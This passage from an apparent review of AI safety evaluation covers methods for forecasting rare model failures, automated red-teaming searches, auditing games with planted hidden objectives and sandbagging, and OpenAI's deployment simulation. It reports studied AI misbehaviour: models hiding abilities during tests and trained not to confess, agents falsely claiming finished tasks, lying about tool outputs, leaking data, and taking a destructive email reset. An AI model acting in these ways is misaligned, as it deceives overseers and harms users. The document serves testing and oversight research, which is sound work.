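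The researchers also tested the method on ordinary instructions instead of hostile queries. They gave Claude 100,000 system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model, for jobs such as sales or medical assistance. Claude then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Anthropic's summary gives those figures, but developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test has made the bad option the more likely choice. In those cases, the average error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline, a smaller advantage.

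All these deployments were imaginary, and the researchers drew their queries from the same source as the test. They did not compare any forecast with real traffic. They think the line could extend to billions of queries, but checking it at that scale would be too expensive.

### When a dangerous group is missing from the sample

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out where the errors in these forecasts come from. For the highest score in the deployment, they show that:

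forecast − actual score = rank term + curvature term − missing-group term + remainder

Fitting a line to a few ranked scores produces the rank term even if the true tail is perfectly straight. With ten scores, the term is positive on average, even for a deployment 10,000 times the size of the test, so the method tends to overpredict. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their worst-query forecasts, only about a third of which were too low.

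The curvature term makes the forecast too high if high scores become scarce faster than the line assumes, and too low if they become scarce more slowly. The remainder shrinks as the test grows for some distributions but not for others. In Schwarzer and Niekum's study of a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the shape of the tail varied greatly with what they measured and how many conversations they used, so no single correction will work everywhere.

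The missing-group term, which is the dangerous one, appears when a small group of much riskier inputs is present in deployment but absent from the test. Suppose that 20 of the refund agent's 100,000 messages include a forwarded email from a former employee, and that each of these has a 90% chance of getting an undue refund. A random test of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary messages, and the testers forecast a worst case of 1 in 12. The line may fit the ordinary messages perfectly, so the testers can't tell from the fit that a group is missing.

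Schwarzer and Niekum reproduced this in a password game. They told a small language model never to reveal a secret password, then tried to extract it. Most of their prompts used familiar tricks, but a few ended in strings of text that a program had optimised to defeat the model. These few were rare enough that the test almost never included one, while the deployment almost always did. In a simplified version of the game, a forecast based on ordinary prompts gave the worst prompt about a 35% chance of success, but the actual chance was about 93%.

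They then tried to train models whose failures would be easier to forecast. At each step they split a pool of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, made a forecast, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. Without further constraints, this procedure often made models more predictable by making them worse. In the simplified game, the forecast for the worst prompt became almost exact, but that prompt's chance of success rose to about 98%. So in their main experiments they blocked adjustments that would increase the risk from an input.

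On new passwords, training cut the squared error of the model's forecasts by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut it by a factor of less than 20. Both kinds of training reduced the worst prompt's chance of success to nearly zero, but the forecasting method changed the model's ordinary behaviour far less.

The second experiment used a program that moves through an eight-by-eight grid to a goal. Most grids had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them, so a test of 100 grids had an 86% chance of including no trapped grid. The risk score measured how far the program's result fell short of the best possible one. The special training reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, and ordinary training reduced it 15-fold. The special training did better only after a further statistical correction to the forecasts, with a 52-fold reduction against 26-fold for ordinary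 training. The special training also cut the worst shortfall to less than a third of its original level.

In both experiments the researchers created the dangerous group themselves, and their training pools contained examples of it. A developer could use the method against a group it knows about but expects to be rare in tests. The method offers no obvious protection against a group nobody has thought of, and Schwarzer and Niekum say its use on naturally occurring groups is an open question.

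### Making failures common and correcting the estimate

Extrapolation leaves the system as it is. Importance sampling, an older method from statistics, has testers run an altered copy that fails often, then correct for how much more often it fails. Each failure gets a weight:

weight = chance that the real system produces this output ÷ chance that the altered copy produces it

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failures ÷ number of runs

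The refund agent from earlier skips the ledger one time in 5,000 when a confirmation goes missing. Suppose it can do this either by sending the money at once or by apologising to the customer and then sending it. The testers make a careless copy of the agent and run it 100 times.

| | Sends money at once | Apologises, then sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the real agent | 15 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
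| Chance in the careless copy | 15 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected failures in 100 runs of the copy | 15 | 1 |
| Total weight | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The weights add up to 0.02. Dividing by 100 runs gives 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000, which is the correct rate. With the real agent, the testers would have needed 5,000 runs to expect one failure. They can calculate the weights because a language model gives a probability for any text, including text that another model wrote.

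In the second column, the copy has a 37% chance of producing no apologetic failures in 100 runs, and when it produces none, the estimate will usually be too low. If the copy could never apologise, the estimate would settle at 0.00015 no matter how many runs were added. An unbiased estimate therefore requires a copy that can produce every failure the real system can. The estimate will also be steadier if the copy makes all of these failures more common by a similar factor.

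Angell and colleagues built their copies by activation steering. They took the average difference between a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) on harmful and harmless examples, and added it to the activations while the model was writing. Adding more of this difference produces more harmful answers but moves the copy further from the real model, so the weights vary more. To limit this, they could blend the two models' token probabilities or let the real model take over after the first few tokens. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests and used them for all.

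The researchers' estimates from 1,000 steered answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct answers. They report that steering needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling across their experiments, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. But at that probability, 10,000 direct answers contain one failure on average, and more than a third of sets that size contain none. The researchers left requests with no direct failures out of the comparison, so it can't show how well the method works on the rarest failures.

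The faster method made it practical to measure how rewording a request changes the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who measures the risk of one wording very precisely may therefore learn little about the risk of other wordings of the same request.

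Angell and colleagues then combined the two strategies. They used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the 7,725 wordings at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both parts, and the experiment couldn't have exposed an error caused by a group missing from the sample.

### Steering without an altered model

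Some methods leave the model unchanged and select among the texts it writes. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. They asked how often a very small model trained on children's stories would write something extremely hard to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. The program cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new story by a rule that favours difficult text. Repeating this with a stronger and stronger preference for difficulty produces increasingly rare stories, and a statistical correction called umbrella sampling combines them into one estimate.

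The researchers compared this method with directly sampling 4.2 million stories, which used about the same number of generated tokens. Direct sampling found few or no stories in the far tail, while the new method gave estimates for stories many times rarer, with much narrower error ranges. Nobody knows the true probabilities in the far tail. Some of the tail estimates changed by nearly their whole value when the researchers doubled the length of their runs, so they claim only that the estimates are the right order of magnitude.

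The researchers also read the stories and found that many of those the formula scored as hardest to read were not complicated. In one, a character's name turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The formula counted this as one very long word, and the model assigned it a fairly high probability. The researchers had chosen what to measure but had not told the program to look for repetition. A search for a defined failure can therefore find a form of it that nobody described.

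*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failures by resampling partly written text. For example, a program might start with 1,000 partial stories, each with a weight of 0.001. After a few tokens, ten seem likely to become toxic. The program replaces those ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. It reduces the other 990 stories to 500, which share the remaining 0.99. If the model then finishes all 1,000 stories and only three of the copies turn out toxic, the estimated probability is 0.00006. The program can also regroup the stories several times before they are finished. The total weight never changes, so the estimate is right on average, however badly the program predicts which stories will become toxic.

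Bad guesses do make the estimate less precise. Liu and colleagues tested one story opening with a failure probability of about 1.24 in 100,000, repeating the estimate 40 times with 14,336 samples each. Their most efficient version grouped stories first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score. Its estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, and it needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. Using the toxicity score alone took more than twice as many samples as direct sampling, and random grouping took more than five times as many.

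The average looks more accurate than a single estimate would. The best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000 across repetitions, which is larger than the probability itself. The reference figure is also imprecise, since it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million. Liu and colleagues also ran the method of Angell and colleagues with the same number of samples, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. Direct sampling should have a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000. The large savings that Angell and colleagues found therefore don't seem to carry over to every task.

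*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain in efficiency. The researchers again use an altered copy of the model, but they make it by retraining the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) until the failure is common. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original. To test the method, they chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the retraining. On the smaller of their two models, using 128 samples after retraining, 95% of repeated runs typically gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

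That is good enough to tell a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but not from a one-in-five-million failure. The models were also small, at up to 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates took so much sampling. The 800-fold saving came from events defined by which tokens appear in the text, which a program can check without error, while harmful advice is much harder to classify.

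### A defined failure and a sample that reaches it

All of these methods need a rule that decides which answers are failures. If the rule counts only wrong refunds, the refund agent's emails about banks have an elicitation probability of zero.

Testers can sometimes reuse old samples after changing the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure, which raised the true probability from about 4 in 100,000 to 29 in 100,000. When they rescored the stories they had already generated, most versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the new figure. Samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because that method had pushed the model towards the most toxic stories and collected too few of the milder ones that now counted. Testers who may later change their definition of a failure should therefore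 keep samples that they didn't steer too narrowly.

The sample must also include some failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared estimators on small models, using events with known probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. An event occurred when a random input made one particular token the model's top prediction. Methods that searched for such inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and estimated a probability of exactly zero. A developer who didn't know the true probability could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

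Another method avoided estimates of zero by recombining the model's internal activations, but it overestimated the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method was closer to the truth on average but more erratic from one token to the next. It did best or nearly best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that overestimated did best. Before choosing an estimator, developers therefore need to decide how bad it would be to underestimate a risk.

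A nonzero estimate can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues explain that retraining tends to favour the kinds of failure it finds first, which can make other kinds even rarer in the copy. Those other failures would have very large weights, but they hardly ever turn up, so the weights that testers see can look steady. Yang and colleagues warn that steady weights don't guarantee that the copy covers failures testers haven't seen. Their retraining method also relies on a hint about what leads to the failure. For an agent that destroys data, this might be the probability that it issues a delete command. If the agent could destroy data in some other way, the hint would steer the search away from those failures.

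These methods vary only what their designers chose to vary, which in most of the experiments was the model's choice of words. Steering the refund agent's words can't make its ledger run late, so it won't reproduce the double refund. Testers could sample from a simulation that varies such conditions, but they would have to think of the conditions first. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to conversations by adding a simulated user, but their experiments test only single questions.

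## Experiments that measure how many failures a search finds

The methods in the last section estimate how often a defined failure happens. Testers also want to know how many different failures a system has, and what share of them they have found. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave several kinds of search the same number of queries to an openly available OpenAI model. Their own automated search found 47 weaknesses, an earlier automated method found 23, and experts writing prompts by hand found 12. By the researchers' own scoring, automation found about four times as many as the experts. That still doesn't give the share:

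share found = failures found ÷ failures that exist

The automated search found nearly all such weaknesses if the model has 50 of them, but less than 1% if it has 5,000. Researchers have two main ways to get the total. They can plant the failures themselves, so that they know how many there are, or estimate the number by comparing what two separate teams find.

### How an automated search works

An automated search repeats four steps:

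1. Propose a scenario.
2. Run the system in it.
3. Score how close the system came to failing.
4. Make small changes to the most promising scenarios and run those.

The score matters because a plain pass or fail doesn't show whether the program is getting closer to a failure. For example, the refund agent's double refund depends on the customer writing again before the first refund appears in the ledger. Testers can score each passing test by how many minutes after the refund appears the customer writes again, and the program keeps any change that lowers the score.

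| Try | Refund appears in the ledger after | Customer writes again after | Minutes to spare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 60 minutes | 58 | One refund |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 35 minutes | 33 | One refund |
| 3 | 12 minutes | 35 minutes | 23 | One refund |
| 4 | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | −5 | Two refunds |

Nobody had to think of the combination in the last row, but the testers did have to choose a score related to double refunds and let the program vary both delays.

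Aviation engineers used such searches before language models became common. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for near-collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Their program controlled the random events in a simulation, mainly how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It scored each simulated flight like this:

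score = outcome + sum of the logarithms of the events' probabilities

The outcome is a fixed bonus if the aircraft nearly collide, and otherwise minus the closest distance between them. The second term steers the search towards likely accidents. Without it, a search can nearly always produce a crash by choosing absurd events, such as an oncoming car swerving at the last moment. The program explored a branching tree of possible events, returning most often to branches that had scored well and occasionally trying ones it had rarely explored.

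The search found a near-collision between two aircraft from 18 of 100 starting positions, using 2,000 simulated flights for each position. With three aircraft and 1,000 flights per position, it found one from 25 of 100. These aren't failure rates; in ordinary simulations, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision about once in 5,700 encounters. One of the three-aircraft cases showed a problem the developers already knew about. The aircraft exchanged messages in pairs, all three ended up with conflicting messages, and the system told them all to follow the same climb rate.

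For the other 82 two-aircraft starting positions, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. They also simulated perfect sensors and pilots who always followed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search couldn't find a failure that began with a wrong altitude reading or a pilot who ignored an instruction.

A second experiment ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was meant to replace, and rewarded the search for finding accidents that happened only with ACAS X. The search found such accidents from 10 of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X was much safer overall, so average results would not have shown these cases.

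A search also needs near misses to guide it, and a well-trained system may produce few. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this by learning where weaker versions of a system failed, then testing the finished version in similar situations. This method can miss failures that occur only in the finished version, because the weaker versions provide no examples of them.

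### Searching for different failures

When the target is a language model, the score is usually a judge model's rating of how harmful an answer is. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a search for the highest score tends to find one trick that works and then repeat it. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) give the example of an attacker model that learns only to provoke swearing, because swearing is enough to trigger a general safety classifier. They instead trained their attacker model on a list of explicit goals, each with its own marking scheme. It also got better at goals that were not on the list, although somebody still had to write each new goal down for it.

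Quality-diversity search rewards difference directly. In the best-known version, MAP-Elites (2015), testers draw up a grid, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. The program keeps the best attack it has found for each cell. A new attack competes only with the current holder of its own cell, so one strong trick can't crowd out everything else. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) credits a 2024 method called Rainbow Teaming with applying this to language models. The usual measure, which *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) sets out, is:

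grid coverage = cells filled ÷ cells in the grid

A search that finds 300 successful prompts, all in three cells of a 64-cell grid, has 5% coverage, while one that finds 40 successful prompts in 40 different cells has 63%.

*T-MAP* (2026) compares five searches for failures in an AI agent that could use tools such as email, a web browser and a file system. The grid paired eight kinds of risk with eight styles of attack, making 64 cells. Every search except the first in the table tried 300 prompts in each of five environments. The table's figures are averages over the best prompts in the 64 cells.

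| Search | Agent refused | Agent carried out the harmful task in full | Different tool sequences that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated fresh prompts | 63.1% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Improving each cell's prompt from its own results | 50.3% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Adapting successful prompts from other cells | 23.1% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| *T-MAP* | 12.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

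Borrowing from other cells doubled the success rate. The *T-MAP* method adds a model that analyzes why earlier attempts succeeded or failed, and a record of which tool calls tend to work in sequence.

The last column is a useful check on the grid. *T-MAP* filled about 37 of the 64 cells with fully successful attacks, but these involved only about 22 different sequences of tool calls, so many cells must have held the same actions under a different label. The paper cautions that coverage of the grid isn't a definitive measure of diversity. Coverage can also be easy to achieve. Wei and colleagues report full coverage of six threat categories, which takes only one high-scoring prompt in each.

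High coverage doesn't limit how severe the worst remaining failure can be, either. In a preprint, *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) built an artificial grid of 576 cells and gave each one a known severity, with the worst set at 1. They ran a search over the grid and "repaired" every cell it reached.

| Cells repaired | Worst severity left |
|---|---|
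| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Repairing 96% of cells guarantees that at most 4% are still bad, which also limits the average severity. It doesn't limit the maximum, because the one terrible cell may be among those left. Shihab and Afrin prove that no formula based on coverage alone can do so. A limit on the worst case needs two more quantities:

worst severity left ≤ worst severity among the attacks retested + L × r

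Here r is the greatest distance between any possible attack and the nearest one the testers tried, and L is the fastest that severity can change with distance. For attacks in ordinary language, testers would need a measure of distance that captures meaning. A grid of categories doesn't supply one, because two messages in the same cell can differ enormously, and attacks of a kind that nobody put on the grid have no cell. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* groups prompts by how compatible their texts are instead of using a fixed grid, but this could still put two wordings of one failure in different groups.

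Varied attacks may also help less than expected in repairing a model. Shihab and Afrin attacked a model that grades the steps of mathematical solutions, then retrained it on the attacks that worked. The retraining made the model much harder to fool, but they attribute the gain to training on attacks in general rather than to the variety of the attacks.

### Planting faults to learn the total

Software engineers sometimes insert flaws on purpose to see how many their testers catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions this practice among ways to estimate what remains undiscovered. If testers find 15 of 20 planted flaws, they have found 75% of them. If they also find 30 natural flaws, the estimated total is about 40 natural flaws, but this estimate holds only if natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

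In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers. Three of the four teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). With so few teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Such experiments are also hard to repeat, because auditors who know the objective can't take part again.

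A detection rate also needs a count of false alarms, since a team that flags every model will never miss a bad one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models for this reason. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, three of them harmless and two that hid their abilities during tests. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the other two, so they classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

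Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a program so that they could repeat the game hundreds of times. They trained each of 56 models to show one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to it. The program, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. They ran the program 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

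With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% when the target had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. It fell to 22.2% when the target had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. So a tool can look good on one set of planted faults and nearly useless on another, even when both sets contain the same 14 behaviours.

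Tools also changed which faults the investigator found. Using chat alone, it identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17. When the researchers gave it summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, the count for deference rose to 41, but the count for animal welfare fell to 37 because the investigator spent less effort on its own questions. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the investigator mistook this for flattery and missed the fault.

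Most of these games plant a single fault in each model, but real systems may have many, and the number seems to make a large difference. *Beyond Single Bugs*, a 2025 study of language models that search computer code for security flaws, reports that one model found 91% of flaws when each file contained one, but 39% when each contained nine. In most of the programming languages it covers, models typically found three or four of the nine flaws and then seemed to stop searching.

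Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier, because narrow training on one behaviour leaves a compact trace inside the model, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues point out that a team that deliberately trains a model to fool its auditors may produce a fault that is harder to detect than an accidental one. The investigators in these games also knew there might be a fault to find. And somebody had to think of each planted fault, so even finding all of them would be little evidence that a search can find failures nobody has imagined.

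### Open-ended exploration of live agents

Letting curious people experiment freely with a working system may reveal failures that nobody has imagined. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did this with six AI agents in *Agents of Chaos*. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an owner, an email account, a chat server, stored files and the ability to run commands. Two of the agents used Claude Opus, and the other four used Kimi K2.5, an openly available model. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them.

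Their paper describes eleven cases of failure. One agent refused to give an outsider the social security number in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when he asked for that instead. Another gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Other agents got stuck in loops that wasted resources, accepted someone posing as their owner, or spread unsafe practices and false accusations to one another. Several reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't.

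The oddest case began as a test of whether an agent would keep an outsider's secret from its owner. The outsider asked the agent to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails because its set-up was incomplete, so it suggested resetting the owner's email software, and the outsider approved. The reset removed the agent's own access to the mail but left the email on the provider's server, and the agent announced that the secret was gone. The tester had been looking for a leak, and no one had planned the missing tool that led to this destructive fix.

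This is good evidence that open-ended exploration can find unrehearsed failures. It gives no failure rate, and Shapira and colleagues write that they did not aim for one, since a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The paper also describes five attempts that the agents resisted, but 11 out of 16 is not a success rate, because the researchers selected the cases, reported only some of the failed attempts, and gave no count of everything they tried. We also can't tell from the eleven cases how many more failures a third week would have produced. The software was at an early stage, and people often had to step in to keep it running, so some of these failures may be specific to that set-up.

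### Estimating the total from two teams

Two teams that search the same system separately can estimate how many failures they both missed. The method, capture-recapture, was first used to count wild animals. Researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones appear in a second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes a version for software, in which one security team does not fix the flaws it finds and a second team searches the same code. Like the Good-Turing estimate, the method uses repeated findings to estimate what nobody has found.

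estimated total = (found by first team × found by second team) ÷ found by both

Suppose one team finds 30 failures in the refund agent, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failures, the total is about 60 (24 ÷ 0.4). The teams have found 42 different failures between them (30 + 24 − 12), so about 18 remain unseen. Chance alone makes this estimate rough, with a 95% interval for the total running from 42, the number already found, to about 79.

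The calculation assumes that a failure which one team finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some failures are easier to find for everyone. Here is a system with 80 failures that would produce exactly the same lists:

| | Easy failures | Hard failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| First team finds | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Second team finds | 12 | 12 | 24 |
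| Both find | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Neither finds | 2 | 36 | 38 |

Within each group, the teams search independently. But most of the overlap comes from the easy failures, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. They estimate that 18 failures remain, but 38 do, and nearly all of those are hard. Littlewood and Strigini's point about separately written programs depends on the same arithmetic.

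A shared blind spot is worse. Suppose the agent has another 40 failures, like the emails about banks, that only someone who had worked in card payments would recognise, and neither team includes such a person. The lists and the estimate of 60 stay the same. Two teams of similar people with similar tools will find many of the same failures, and the more their lists overlap, the fewer failures the formula estimates are left to find.

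The estimate can also be too high. If one team mostly tests outages and the other mostly tests hostile messages, they may share only three findings, and the estimate rises to 240. The teams therefore need to look for the same kinds of failure, but have different enough backgrounds that they miss different ones. They also need a rule for when two findings count as the same failure. If a stricter rule cuts the overlap from 12 to 8, the estimate rises from 60 to 90.

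### What counts as a successful attack

All of these counts depend on the definition of a failure, which researchers disagree about. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest adopted one from earlier work or left it to the model that did the scoring.

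Wan and colleagues then used eight automated judges to mark the same 1,040 answers, which two language models had given under the same attack. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. The first model appeared more vulnerable under one judge's marks (4.4% versus 1.9%), and the second appeared more vulnerable under another's (7.7% versus 3.5%). A human annotator found little difference between the models.

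All eight judges agreed on 928 answers, nearly all of which were obvious failures of the attack, but they split on 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator counted as successes. The annotator was one of the paper's authors, and Wan and colleagues offer her labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes, as when one judge marked refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. The rest came from a dispute over what counts as a failure. Some judges count any answer in which the model goes along with a harmful request. They would count an absurd fake news story about a pizza-powered car, because the model should have refused to write it. Others count only answers that could plausibly cause harm, and they would exclude the story because nobody would believe it. The first rule is easier to apply consistently, and it catches a model that complies but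 does the task badly, which may matter if the next version is more capable. The second is closer to what developers care about, but it requires a judge who knows whether a piece of code would run or whether a claim about a distant country is false.

The choice of what counts as a failure can change how good a search looks. In the *T-MAP* experiments, the agent did not refuse in 88% of cases under the new method and 77% under the ordinary grid search, a modest difference. The difference was larger for harmful tasks that the agent completed, which made up 58% of cases under the new method and 33% under the grid search.

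It also changes the estimate of how many failures remain unseen. Suppose six of the first team's 30 findings are harmless answers, like the pizza story, that the second team would never have listed. Without them, the estimated total falls from 60 to 48 and the number unseen from 18 to 12, although nobody has fixed anything or run another test.

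## Forecasts made before release compared with behaviour in use

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has compared test results from before release with later behaviour in real use for several of its models. None of the language-model experiments described so far made this comparison. OpenAI's researchers replay past conversations using a new model, count how often it misbehaves, and check the counts against real conversations after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

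### How the replays work

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write marking instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze them, and have a model mark every reply. The share it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast.
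5. After release, mark the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

The online shop could replay last month's cases with a new version of its refund agent. If the shop had an outage last month, the replays would include customers who wrote again during it, even if no tester had thought of that situation. The testers or their audit would still have to detect any bad replies.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They removed identifying details from the conversations. They also left out business accounts, coding agents, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

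The GPT-5.4 comparison covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking marked the replies both before and after release, so the "actual" rates below are the rates at which it flagged real replies. If it misses half of all cases both times, a forecast can still look accurate.

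The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the results; for the earlier models, they worked retrospectively. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the results. Their analysis uses the second set, which came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the forecasts as pre-registered but doesn't mention the revision.

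### Whether a problem would get better or worse

The researchers compared the simulation with a set of hard prompts that OpenAI already used before releases, taken from real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the system card for GPT-5.4, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. These rates may still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last.

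The comparison covers nine kinds of harmful content across three changes of model, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of them, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, while the hard prompts did so in seven. In the other 14 cases, where the changes were smaller, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times.

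Nine of the 13 large changes come from the retrospective part of the study. The other four concern GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all of them right, while the hard prompts got two right. When small changes are included, each method was right about seven of GPT-5.4's nine categories.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concerned extremism. All four models scored 0.0% for unsafe answers to those prompts, which implied no change in real use. In fact, the rate in use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2, and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. These rates rest on few cases, since 0.8 per 100,000 is about two in a sample of 200,000, but the rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was more than fivefold.

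### How often it would happen

According to OpenAI, half of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. A developer can also make a decent forecast without any simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption, and overall it didn't. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse.

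The table shows three of its better forecasts and three of its worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
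| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome:

penalty = −[actual rate × log(forecast) + (1 − actual rate) × log(1 − forecast)]

The penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the actual rate, and it is larger for errors about common behaviours. The forecast for made-up facts drew a larger penalty than the one for calculator hacking, even though it was wrong by a factor of 2.5 rather than 21, because made-up facts were nine times as common. That loss slightly outweighed what the simulation had gained from its excellent forecast about tools.

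Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than an assumption of no change for eight of those, but for only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. An assumption of no change is also bound to be wrong by at least that factor for all 11. A developer would also have to deal with false signals, such as the forecast that made-up facts would fall by half when they rose by a fifth.

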